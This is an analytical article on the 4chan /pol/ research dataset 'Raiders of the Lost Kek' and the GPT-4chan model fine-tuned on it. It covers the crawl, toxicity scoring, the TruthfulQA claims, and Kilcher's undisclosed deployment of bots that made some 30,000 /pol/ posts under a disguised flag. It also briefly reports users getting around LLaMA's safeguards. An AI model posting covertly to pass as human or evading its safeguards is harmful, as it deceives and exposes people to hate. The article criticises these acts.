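# The "Raiders of the Lost Kek" 4chan dataset and the GPT-4chan language model

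## 2016 to 2020: how the /pol/ posts were collected and why they were published

"Raiders of the Lost Kek" is a dataset of 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board (/pol/), covering June 2016 to November 2019. /pol/ is an anonymous, lightly moderated politics forum known for racist and extremist posts. ("Kek" is the board's variant of "LOL".) Five researchers in Britain, Germany and the United States published the dataset in January 2020 for the study of online hate and misinformation. In June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher used it to train GPT-4chan, a language model, which is a program that writes text by learning to predict what comes next. Kilcher let the model post on /pol/ without telling the board's users, and released it for others to run. The five researchers did not take part in training, deploying or releasing the model.

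### How 4chan works

Christopher Poole launched 4chan in October 2003, at age 15. It is an imageboard, where a user starts a thread by posting an image with a message, and others reply with text, images or both. Each thread belongs to a board with its own subject. 4chan had 70 boards in January 2020, according to *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), the paper that accompanied the dataset.

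4chan doesn't require an account, and most people post under the default name, "Anonymous". The site still logs their IP addresses and hands them over in response to subpoenas. On /pol/, each post shows a poster ID, a code that stays the same for one user within one thread. Users who want to be recognized across threads can enter a password, from which the site computes a fixed code called a tripcode, but few do. Each post also shows a country flag, which 4chan infers from the IP address unless the user picks a "troll flag" such as Pirate or Communist. Because users can post through proxies, the flags are only rough evidence of where they live.

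Each 4chan board has a limited list of live threads, called the catalogue. A reply moves its thread to the top of the list ("bumps" it), and each new thread pushes the bottom one off. On /pol/, a thread stops rising after 300 bumps, so even popular threads eventually drop off the list. 4chan then moves them to an archive and permanently deletes them within seven days.

4chan's volunteer moderators, called janitors, can delete posts and threads and recommend bans to the site's employees, but they do little of this on /pol/. The board serves as a containment area, where users can discuss things distasteful even by 4chan's standards without disturbing the other boards.

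### Why researchers study the board

Three of the five researchers had already worked on a smaller study, *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo et al., 2016), which analysed 8.3 million /pol/ posts from two and a half months of the 2016 US election season. In that study, 12% of /pol/ posts contained at least one term from a dictionary of more than 1,000 hate terms, compared with 7.3% on 4chan's international board, 6.3% on its sports board and 2.2% in a sample of tweets. Hine and colleagues acknowledged that a word count cannot distinguish sincere slurs from ironic ones, but the gap between /pol/ and Twitter is large enough that it would remain even if many posts were miscounted.

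Hine and colleagues also examined whether the hostility spread beyond the board. Users sometimes post a link to a YouTube video to invite others to harass people in its comments. Open calls for such "raids" break 4chan's rules, so the researchers looked for signs of them in the timing of comments. For 19,568 videos linked from 10,809 threads, they compared when comments appeared on YouTube with when posts appeared in the thread. The more closely the two coincided, the more hateful comments the video tended to attract while the thread was live. Closely synchronised videos also tended to share commenters with other videos, as would be expected if the same people took part in several raids. Hine and colleagues did not claim that this method could identify any single raid.

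Other groups also used posts from the board in their research. *Salvaging the Internet Hate Machine* (2020), from the University of Amsterdam, drew on 3.3 million /pol/ posts to build a lexicon for detecting extreme speech elsewhere online. But Hine and colleagues' data was available only on request and covered only one summer.

### The collection, step by step

Because 4chan deletes its threads, anyone who wants a history of /pol/ has to copy it as it happens. The site offers a public interface (an API) through which programs can read posts as structured data. From the end of June 2016, the researchers' crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, used this interface to read the /pol/ catalogue every five minutes and compare it with earlier versions. Once a thread had dropped out of the catalogue, the crawler fetched a full copy of the thread in its final state from 4chan's archive.

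Because the crawler waited for each thread's final state, it missed about 6% of threads, getting a "not found" error instead. The researchers' manual check suggested that janitors had removed these threads for breaking the rules. Hine and colleagues had reported the same 6%, in nearly the same words, for the first months of the crawl, so it is unclear whether anyone measured the loss again over the whole period. In the 2016 data, the lost threads were also longer, with a median of around 20 posts, compared with 7 for threads that reached the archive. The dataset therefore lacks some of the material that even /pol/'s moderators would not tolerate, presumably including individual posts they deleted while a thread was still live.

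The crawler also broke down on 22 days: 15 October and 16–24 December 2016; 10–12 January and 13 May 2017; and 13 April and 21–27 July 2019.

| Year | Threads | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from 29 June) | 643,535 | 21,892,815 |
| 2017 | 1,123,341 | 44,573,337 |
| 2018 | 922,103 | 39,413,548 |
| 2019 (to 1 November) | 708,932 | 28,649,533 |
| Total | 3,397,911 | 134,529,233 |

Users of /pol/ wrote an average of about 112,000 posts a day, and 390,000 on the day of the 2016 US presidential election. About half of all posts carry a US flag.

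### What a record looks like

The dataset is a single text file. Each line holds one thread in JSON, a standard format of named fields and values. The thread below is an invented example, shortened, and split over several lines to make it easier to read.

```json
{"posts": [
  {"no": 100000001,
   "time": 1504873800,
   "name": "Anonymous",
   "extracted_poster_id": "aB3dE9xZ",
   "country": "GB",
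   "country_name": "United Kingdom",
   "filename": "ballot_box",
   "com": "What time do polling stations open in Norway?",
   "replies": 1,
   "archived_on": 1504881000,
   "entities": [{"entity_text": "Norway", "entity_label": "GPE",
                 "entity_start": 38, "entity_end": 44}],
   "perspectives": {"TOXICITY": 0.03, "SEVERE_TOXICITY": 0.01,
                    "INFLAMMATORY": 0.08, "PROFANITY": 0.02,
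                    "INSULT": 0.02, "OBSCENE": 0.01, "SPAM": 0.10}},
  {"no": 100000017,
   "time": 1504874100,
   "name": "Anonymous",
   "extracted_poster_id": "Qr7tU2vW",
   "country": "NO",
   "country_name": "Norway",
   "com": ">>100000001 It varies from town to town."}
]}
```

The field "no" is the post's number, "time" is when it was posted, in seconds since the start of 1970, and "com" is the text. The second post begins with the number of the first, which is how 4chan users mark a reply. Most of the fields come directly from 4chan's interface, but the interface had stopped supplying the poster ID for archived threads, so the crawler read it from the web pages and recovered it for 95% of posts.

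The researchers did not save pictures, although 27% of posts had one. They kept each picture's file name, its dimensions and a digital fingerprint computed from the file. A user of the dataset can often use the fingerprint to find the picture in unofficial 4chan archives.

### The added labels

The researchers themselves added the last two fields of the first post, "entities" and "perspectives". They filled the "entities" field by running every post through spaCy, a free language-processing library that picks out names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates and similar items ("GPE" in the example marks a country, city or state). Donald Trump is the most frequent name, appearing in 2.46 million posts. SpaCy also found a date in 69% of all posts, which looks odd. Papasavva and colleagues don't explain this, but the software may have mistaken the long post numbers in replies for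 dates.

For the "perspectives" field they used Perspective, a free Google service that rates a text from 0 to 1 on various qualities. Between 2 and 9 January 2020 they obtained seven scores for every post that contained text:

| Score | Share of posts above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 37% |
| Inflammatory | 36% |
| Insult | 35% |
| Profanity | 33% |
| Obscene | 30% |
| Severe toxicity | 27% |
| Spam | 16% |

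Severe toxicity differs from toxicity in being less sensitive to friendly uses of swear words.

The 37% figure measures toxicity, which covers plenty of ordinary rudeness as well as hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built the service, explains in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* that a comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a conversation. Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2025), in *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, repeated the five-minute crawl from May 2024 and ran a hate-speech classifier over just under half a million /pol/ posts. It labelled 11.2% of them as hate, close to the 12% that Hine and colleagues found with their dictionary. The methods and years differ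 too much for the match to mean much, but both figures suggest that far fewer than 37% of posts are hate speech.

A single post's toxicity score is also hard to interpret. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or examine Perspective API and concluded that its scores do not correspond to agreement among raters, to severity or to how common toxic speech is. That conclusion contradicts a common explanation, repeated in *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), that a score of 0.7 means seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores against a collection of texts that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real forum resembles. Readers also disagree about what is toxic. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley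 and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a given comment toxic.

Perspective underrates some hateful texts and overrates some harmless ones, and /pol/ posts are hard for it to score. It rates each text without the surrounding conversation, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses hate that depends on background knowledge. /pol/ users have exploited this kind of weakness. In September 2016, after Google announced a machine-learning tool against trolling, they organised a campaign to replace slurs with the names of technology companies, and Hine and colleagues found that use of the word "google" rose to more than five times its normal rate on the board. Merely mentioning a group can also raise a text's score. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation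 tool from Google rates People of Color and gays* gives the example "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment", which scored 32%, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3%. Because /pol/ users constantly argue about ethnic and religious groups, some of their harmless posts have probably received high scores for this reason.

Papasavva and colleagues preferred Perspective to rival tools partly because Jigsaw had trained it on comments of any length, while most alternatives were trained on tweets. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation omits. If that limit already applied in January 2020, the scores of longer posts are based only on their openings.

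Google also retrained the models from time to time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the outputs of well-known language models with a newer version and got a different ranking. The /pol/ researchers guarded against this better than many by recording the scoring dates and the version of each model. Researchers can repeat the scoring only until 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

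### Why they released it

Papasavva and colleagues posted the *Raiders of the Lost Kek* preprint on 21 January 2020, twelve days after the scoring ended, and published the final version at a conference on web and social media that May. They gave four reasons for releasing the data.

"Raiders of the Lost Kek" gives three reasons for publishing the posts. First, others could use the board's hate speech and coded language as a baseline for comparison or to train classifiers that detect such speech. The dataset is less ready for training classifiers than it may sound, because nobody had labelled its posts as hateful or harmless. A classifier trained on the supplied Perspective scores would learn that tool's judgements, including its mistakes. Second, 4chan influences other sites, so researchers could use the posts to trace how stories and memes travel across the web. Third, the period covers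 events that people would want to study in retrospect, including the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections and the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville.

The fourth reason, the difficulty of collecting the material, is perhaps the strongest. Building a crawler takes skill and time, and a crawler started in 2020 could not recover threads that 4chan had deleted in 2016. Unofficial archives existed, but Papasavva and colleagues found them abandoned, designed for browsing or only partly public. *Generally Curious*, in the same conference's 2020 proceedings, describes an open collection of 13.7 million replies from recurring /pol/ threads, so Papasavva and colleagues were not quite right to believe that theirs was the only 4chan dataset anyone could freely download. Their dataset was about ten times as large.

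"Raiders of the Lost Kek" closes by suggesting wider uses for the data, which it calls "an invaluable resource for training algorithms in natural language processing", for modelling slang, and for detecting hate speech, fake news and conspiracy theories. Most of these uses involve analysing text. The paper does not mention generating text, but its wording covers language models, which are natural language processing algorithms.

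To serve these aims, Papasavva and colleagues followed the FAIR principles, widely used guidelines for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They gave the dataset a permanent identifier on Zenodo, a public research repository, made the download free, chose a standard format and documented the fields. They described the data as reusable because they had released it in full. These measures concern how easily people can get and use the data, not what they might use it for.

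### The ethics statement

Papasavva and colleagues discussed ethics in one short paragraph. They wrote that 4chan posts are typically anonymous, but that analysing the activity that links on 4chan generate on other services could potentially identify users. They said they had followed standard ethical guidelines and had not tried to de-anonymise anyone. They also said that collecting and releasing the data did not violate the terms of 4chan's interface.

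The last point is plausible, but it doesn't resolve much. A May 2024 copy of 4chan's published rules for its interface limits programs to one request per second, requires them to name 4chan as the source and forbids them to clone the site. The rules are written for people who build apps, and do not mention research or whether posters have agreed to anything.

Other work on the board shows what more Papasavva and colleagues could have said or done. In 2016 Hine and colleagues reported that an ethics officer at University College London had approved their study and that they kept the data encrypted. The 2020 paper has neither statement. This does not prove that there was no approval, and encrypting a file that anyone may download would make no sense. Bermudez-Villalva and colleagues, who also published the posts they collected, obtained ethical approval and kept only the text, without times,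 flags or poster IDs. Leaving out those details makes posters harder to identify, but it also makes the file useless for tracing how a story spread or how a board reacted to an event, two of the purposes for which Papasavva and colleagues released their dataset.

The ethics paragraph also covers only the people who post. Some /pol/ posts are about private individuals, and Papasavva and colleagues review an earlier study that used posts from the board to detect doxing, the publication of someone's personal details to expose them to harassment. The ethics paragraph does not mention the victims of doxing, who never chose to appear on 4chan. It also does not mention the misuse of models trained on the data. Papasavva and colleagues warned readers that the posts were highly toxic, racist and hateful, and recommended them as training material, but did not discuss the possibility that a program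 trained on them would write similar posts.

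## June 2022: how GPT-4chan was trained, tested and set to post on 4chan

Two years later, Yannic Kilcher built a program that did that. The work took about three months, according to Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford PhD student who read the messages on Kilcher's public chat server for The Gradient's *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (2022). Kilcher first planned a research paper on whether the model could pass for human on 4chan, but made a YouTube video instead.

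### Training on the posts

Kilcher started from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The open-source research group EleutherAI had released it in 2021 for anyone to download and modify. It could already write fluent English because its developers had trained it on the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of varied text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, but OpenAI had not released them. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) that GPT-3's safeguards would have prevented such a project.

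Kilcher then fine-tuned GPT-J, which means that he trained it further on a narrower body of text, in this case the posts in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. He made one pass over the data, according to ykilcher's *GPT-4chan*, the model card that he published under his username. (A model card is a document that sets out a model's training data, intended uses and limits.)

The dataset stores threads as structured records, but a language model works on plain text, so Kilcher had to convert the records into text. Under *This is the worst AI ever*, his Reddit announcement posted as ykilcher, a user pasted output that shows roughly what this text looked like. A row of dashes opens a thread, and a shorter row separates the posts. Each post starts with its number, and a reply then gives the number of the post it answers. With this layout, the model could learn how replies relate to earlier posts and write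 a whole thread. The pasted output has no flags, times or toxicity scores, so Kilcher had apparently left them out. The pictures were missing too, and many replies to a picture make little sense without it.

Training splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then adjusts the weights so that each token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. In symbols, training lowers this quantity, called the loss:

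$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. The term $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A token adds nothing to the loss if this probability is 1, and adds more the closer the probability is to 0.

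The formula has no term for whether a text is true or decent. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose 30% of replies to a certain kind of post are insults. A model that gives insults a probability of 10% has an average loss of 0.76, and one that gives them 50% has a loss of 0.69. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.61, at 30%. Training therefore pushes the model to insult people about as often as the board's users did, without being instructed to. A politer model would have required an extra step, such as removing hostile posts from the data.

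People who tried the public demo soon found that harmless prompts could produce hateful text. On Reddit, one commenter typed "hi" and got a rant about illegal immigrants and Black Americans, and another typed "hello" and got a self-introduction by a white nationalist. "The meaning of life", however, produced upbeat advice about finding fulfilment, which another user attributed to GPT-J's original training. These results are probably not typical, since people tend to share the striking ones. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Cramer described four trials with harmless tweets as prompts. Three gave hostile output, one of which consisted only of a racial slur, while another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

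### Using the model to detect toxic text

In the model card, Kilcher suggested that GPT-4chan could help to detect toxic text without any labelled examples. The method compares how probable a text is under GPT-4chan with how probable it is under GPT-J:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{4chan}}(x) - \log p_{\text{J}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the text, and each model's probability for it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A positive $s(x)$ means that the text is more typical of /pol/ than of GPT-J's general training text. The numbers in this example are invented:

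| Comment | Probability under GPT-4chan | Probability under GPT-J | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut up, idiot" | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | +3.9 |
| "Thank you, doctor" | 0.0000005 | 0.000005 | −2.3 |

Long or unusual sentences have a low probability under both GPT-4chan and GPT-J, so GPT-4chan's figure alone would largely measure length and rarity. Subtracting one model's figure from the other's removes most of that effect.

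The method might catch some coded hate that Perspective misses, because GPT-4chan's training data includes the board's slang, such as the company names that users substituted for slurs in 2016. But $s(x)$ measures resemblance to /pol/ rather than toxicity, so a polite post about the 2017 French election in the board's usual style could score high and a racist essay in formal prose could score low. Kilcher called the first results "promising" but gave no accuracy figures, so it is hard to know how much these problems matter in practice.

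### Was it "more truthful" than GPT-3?

Kilcher also wrote in the model card that GPT-4chan "does significantly outperform GPT-J (and GPT-3)" on the TruthfulQA test, and he told a critic on Twitter that it was "more truthful" than GPT-3.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed TruthfulQA to measure how often language models repeat common false beliefs. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of such beliefs, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. There are multiple-choice versions and a version with written answers.

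In the multiple-choice version called MC1, each question has one true answer and four or five false ones. The testing software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and treats the most probable as the model's choice. The score is the share of questions on which that choice is true.

| | MC1 score | Correct answers out of 817 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | 0.21 | 172 |
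| GPT-4chan | 0.225 | 184 |
| Random guessing | 0.226 | 185 |

The GPT-3 score comes from HyperAI's *Truthfulqa*, a listing of benchmark results. The other two scores come from a TruthfulQA co-author's comment on the LessWrong post *Linkpost and discussion AI trained on 4chan becomes hate*. The comment also said that a new model from Anthropic had reached 0.31.

GPT-4chan beat GPT-3 by about a dozen questions and did no better than guessing. Kilcher called the difference significant, but in the model card he applied that term to any difference larger than the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by luck. Researchers usually require about twice that. GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage because Lin and colleagues had used it to select 437 of the questions, discarding those it consistently got right.

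Kurenkov objected that when every model in a comparison scores below chance, a higher score may only mean more random answers. Models can score below chance on this test because its false answers are things people often write, and a model that predicts human text well will give them high probability. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-J was 12% less truthful on multiple choice than the smallest model in its family. If fine-tuning on /pol/ made GPT-J less likely to choose some common misconceptions, its score would rise towards chance. Kurenkov argued that fine-tuning on random strings would have raised the score even more.

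In the written-answer version, which TruthfulQA's authors prefer, the model writes its own reply, and human judges rate whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. A reply counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" passes, and so does a true statement that has nothing to do with the question. These are some of the results that Lin and colleagues reported:

| | Truthful | Informative | Both |
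|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (125 million weights) | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

GPT-Neo, a tiny model, scores twice as high as GPT-3 on truthfulness, but nearly half of its answers are uninformative. A different prompt almost tripled GPT-3's score with no change to its weights, so calling a model "more truthful than GPT-3" means little without specifying the prompt GPT-3 was given.

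GPT-4chan also scored higher than GPT-J on written answers, and Kurenkov suggested that this may be because its replies were irrelevant to the questions. That seems plausible for a model trained to write forum posts, but it remains a guess until someone rates how informative the replies were.

Kilcher made a better argument when he told Vice that some of his results "exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks". Vee (2022) agreed in *Automated Trolling* that he had made a compelling point about TruthfulQA and a legitimate contribution to AI research. Kurenkov wrote that he knew of nowhere that Kilcher had presented the result this way, but the Vice interview comes close. The contribution is modest, because Lin and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that most models scored below chance on multiple choice, and that a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always answering "No comment".

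### A second model with the opposite result

A 2026 model called Yotsuba weakens the case that training on /pol/ posts improves truthfulness. Its developers used a cleaned version of the same corpus but started from Qwen 2.5 7B, a much stronger open model than GPT-J. According to frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, the model's TruthfulQA score fell from 56.33 to 48.54. Both scores are from MC2, a multiple-choice version of the test in which each question has several true and several false answers. MC2 measures the share of the model's probability that falls on the true ones. The scores can't be compared with GPT-4chan's 0.225, but the direction of the change is still informative.

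frzr-labs attributed the drop to the conspiracy theories and satire in the training data. That may be part of the reason, but Yotsuba also lost 8.5 points on a mathematics test, 4.3 on a harder test of general knowledge and 4.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Conspiracy theories are an unlikely cause of worse mathematics. Fine-tuning on a narrow and messy body of text seems to have weakened the model more generally, although it gained about a point on two of the other tests.

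A general weakening could explain both results, though this is an inference from two models that differ in several ways. In 2021, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA because they were better at reproducing popular errors. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that stronger models now tend to score higher, apparently even before any training aimed at truthfulness. If both models lost some of what they had learned, GPT-J's score probably rose because it lost some popular errors, and Qwen's probably fell because it lost knowledge that had helped it prefer true answers.

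Kurenkov's idea of a drift towards random answers also fits if Qwen started above chance. If the questions had equal numbers of true and false answers, chance on MC2 would be 50, so Qwen would be above chance and Yotsuba close to it. frzr-labs did not report the actual chance level.

The two simpler explanations each fit only one model well. If /pol/ posts made models more truthful, Yotsuba's score should have risen, and if they mainly taught falsehoods, GPT-4chan's should have fallen, although a model already below chance had less room to fall. Fine-tuning GPT-J and Qwen on the same amount of harmless forum text would help test whether the content of /pol/ mattered. If GPT-J's score rose and Qwen's fell again, that content probably had little to do with either change.

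### Posting on /pol/

Before he published the model, Kilcher let it post on /pol/, the board it imitated, without telling users there. Vice, citing his video, reported that he ran nine copies of the bot for 24 hours and that they posted about 15,000 times. Kilcher said this was more than 10% of all posts on /pol/ that day. The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale* gives a roughly consistent figure of 150,000 daily posts. After users worked out that they were dealing with bots, he adjusted the bots and sent them back in, according to Vee. In total, the bots made over 30,000 posts in a few days.

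Users noticed the bots partly because of the flag beside their posts. Kilcher had disguised the bots' location, so 4chan showed them as posting from the Seychelles. Posts in different threads are normally hard to link, but users could easily connect these because the same rare flag kept appearing all over the board. They began to call the poster "seychelles anon", according to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022). Kilcher told The Verge that users wondered why someone from the Seychelles was posting in every thread and making "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves".

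Users first considered other explanations, including government agents, whom they constantly suspect of infiltrating the board. Kurenkov reports that the frequency of the posts eventually convinced them that the posts came from a bot. Even then, nobody suggested a language model.

The episode is weak evidence about whether people can recognise machine-written text. The flag and the volume of posts gave the bots away, so a single bot that posted occasionally under a common flag might have lasted much longer. But /pol/ is also an easy place to pass for human, because most posts are short and odd behaviour is normal there. One Reddit commenter recalled a chat-room bot that replied by repeating a message from old logs that shared a rare word with the latest one. The commenter said it convinced dozens of people that it was human.

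It is also unclear how hostile the bots' posts were. Kilcher told Vice that they were "by far the mildest, most timid content" on 4chan. Cramer estimated from her four trials that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic, but three hostile results out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%. The training data gives a somewhat better basis for a guess. In that dataset, 37% of posts had toxicity scores above 0.5. If the bots matched that rate, about 11,000 of their posts would have scored above 0.5. Vee found that Kilcher's video featured only the model's blandest output, so it doesn't settle the question. The extra video that supposedly held the raw posts was a "Rickroll", a prank link to a Rick Astley song.

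In the model card, Kilcher strongly advised others against using the model in the real world unless they understood its behaviour well and strictly limited the scope, impact and duration of its use. His own experiment followed this advice only in part. He limited how long the bots ran and how much they posted, but not strictly, since they could still make a tenth of a board's daily posts.

### What Kilcher released and withheld

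Kilcher published his video on 3 June 2022. He also made the following public:

- the model's weights, which he uploaded to Hugging Face
- the code needed to run the model on a server
- a demo website where anyone could enter a prompt and read the result, with the warning "This thing is vile", as Boing Boing's *AI text generator trained on 4chan* (2022) reported
- the model card and test results

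He withheld the code that the bots used to post on 4chan. He offered his logs of the bots' exchanges with users only to AI researchers who contacted him. He described the posting code to The Verge as "engineering-wise the hard part", and argued that without it his release did little to help anyone repeat the experiment. The Verge pointed out that people with coding knowledge could have used the released model to reconstruct the bots.

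## June and July 2022: the objections, Hugging Face's decision and the open letter

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor who directed medical imaging research at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, found GPT-4chan on Hugging Face on 3 June, the day Kilcher released it. She asked Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company, whether she knew about it. Oakden-Rayner soon became the project's best-known critic. She objected to Kilcher's running the bots on /pol/ and to his letting anyone download the weights, and most other critics focused on the same two acts. In the Hugging Face discussion that Kathryn Cramer had opened as KCramer, Oakden-Rayner wrote that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves".

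### An experiment without consent

Oakden-Rayner argued that the posting was an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, quotes a mock ethics application that Oakden-Rayner tweeted. In it, a bot would post 30,000 discriminatory comments on a forum with many underage users and members of the groups it insulted, without informing them or asking for consent. She said that no ethics board would approve this, and that medicine has such boards because its researchers have a history of harming people, usually from disempowered groups.

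She is almost certainly right about the plan as she wrote it. Ethics boards do approve some studies that deceive participants, but usually only if the risk is low and the participants are given an explanation afterwards. Kilcher's video explained the experiment only to those who happened to watch it. Her statement that the board has many teenage users is harder to check, because posters are anonymous and she gave no figures, but the adults on the board had not consented either.

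Kilcher told Vice that he was not an academic and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". Not being an academic doesn't answer the ethical objection, since his job made no difference to the people reading the posts, though it would be a good answer to a charge of breaking a university's rules. "Prank" also doesn't fully describe the project, because he had first planned a research paper and he offered his logs to researchers.

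Kilcher also said that bots and bad language were "completely expected" on /pol/, as The Verge reported, and that nobody there was hurt. He may well be right about most regular users, but he had not measured whether anyone was hurt, and the bots did change the board somewhat. According to Mellor, users kept accusing each other of being bots after Kilcher had switched his off. Kilcher said in the video that people were still discussing what it meant to have AIs on the site.

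Roman Ring, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, worried about the bots' effect on users' views. He argued, in comments quoted by The Next Web, that the bots had amplified and solidified 4chan's echo chamber, and that it was "not impossible" that they had pushed somebody over the edge. Ring called the first effect self-evident, which is too strong, because nobody compared users' views before and after. The second claim is very weak, since the same could be said of almost any post on /pol/. Kurenkov was more careful in The Gradient. He thought that the bots had reinforced the board's culture and that the effect might have been small but not negligible, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

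### The demand for a concrete harm

Kilcher's main reply covered both the release and the posting. In the discussion KCramer had opened, he asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete instance of harm that would not be possible with GPT-2 (an older OpenAI model that anyone can download), GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He complained to Vice that his critics used "harm" like a magic word.

Kurenkov compared this reply to publishing a malware toolkit and pointing out days later that nobody had yet shown any damage. Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the real issue was how foreseeable the harm was. The timing supports them, because Kilcher made his demand on 6 June, three days after the release, when anyone planning to misuse the model would barely have started.

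This kind of harm would always be hard to document. The researcher Anna Rogers compared exposure to hateful text with passive smoking, because its effects on mental health add up. If the bots made many readers slightly worse off, critics could not identify any particular victim. A harasser using the weights would have no reason to reveal which model wrote the messages. The missing evidence is therefore only weak support for Kilcher's position, but without it his critics cannot confirm their prediction.

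Two public registers of AI incidents list the case, but neither adds new evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 259* records an allegation that Kilcher's system harmed users of a social platform, under the category "exposure to toxic content". In 2026 the entry was still based only on the Vice and Verge articles, both about Kilcher's own bots. It also wrongly attributes GPT-J to OpenAI. The OECD's *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech* (2022) makes the stronger claim that the bots caused "significant harm to online communities", in a summary labelled "AI generated".

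### Did the weights make harassment easier?

Critics of the release feared automated harassment. One user in the Hugging Face discussion argued that single messages from a demo were less dangerous than the far greater number a program could generate and post. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked Vice's readers to imagine a hundred coordinated people doing what Kilcher had done alone.

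Kilcher's comparison with a list of swear words is weak. A list cannot follow a conversation, and he had praised GPT-4chan in his video because it "could respond to context". GPT-J is a better comparison, since anyone could have downloaded it and the /pol/ dataset and repeated the training, but releasing GPT-4chan saved them that work. As Kurenkov pointed out in The Gradient, Kilcher had also explained his method and supplied code for running the model, which would help someone who could program but knew little about AI.

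Kilcher answered that he had withheld the posting code, which was the hard part. He added on Twitter that most websites require logins, and that even 4chan had blocked him. Withholding the code would probably hinder an AI researcher more than an experienced spammer, who may find it easier to get past a website's defences than to train a model. If, as he said, his method could not work on most other sites, withholding the code mainly protected 4chan.

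Kilcher also told Vice that the model was "very unsuitable for running targeted anything" because it tended to misbehave in odd ways. This is plausible for a model of its size in 2022. The odd behavior would have hampered a campaign against a particular person, but it would matter less to someone who only wanted to flood a forum with abuse. Kilcher eventually conceded to Kurenkov that the effect of more information is "never exactly zero", but doubted that it was significant here.

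Events the following year partly supported Kilcher's position. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, reported that 4chan users had obtained LLaMA, a newer language model from Meta, and were sharing guides to setting it up. Many said they had found ways around its safeguards against xenophobic content. By then, people who wanted a hateful model did not need Kilcher's. But their efforts also show that some of the board's users were willing to adapt a model, so the critics' fear was less hypothetical than Kilcher suggested.

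Kilcher said he had posted the model so that others could reproduce his results. Kurenkov accepted that it might help researchers, for instance in detecting hate speech, but noted that Kilcher could have asked them to email him for the weights, as he did for the logs. He also listed four papers in which researchers had used AI to generate hate speech, none of which involved releasing a model trained to produce it. Access on request would have let most people with a serious reason to check the results reproduce them.

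### Kilcher's defenders and the abuse of Oakden-Rayner

According to The Gradient, users of Reddit's machine-learning forum and the technology discussion site Hacker News generally responded well to the project, while those on Hugging Face and LessWrong were mostly critical. On Twitter, some defenders argued that researchers must be free to train such models, and others were glad that Kilcher had started a conversation about something other people would do anyway.

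A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge offered a more developed defence. The reader argued that sharing a model only tells people how to use mathematics for a certain purpose, and that whoever uses it to hurt someone bears sole responsibility. This principle would excuse the release, but it would also excuse publishing many dangerous things. It can't excuse the posting, because Kilcher was the one using the model. Cramer had already told him that "the bots you make speak for you".

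After her exchange with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. On 9 June she described them as a consequence of speaking out against unethical behaviour in AI. There is no sign that the model wrote any of them, but they are better documented than any harm the critics attributed to the bots.

Kilcher did not concede that the bots had hurt anyone, but he told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project. He said he could have done something equally impactful with a better outcome for the community.

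### What Hugging Face did

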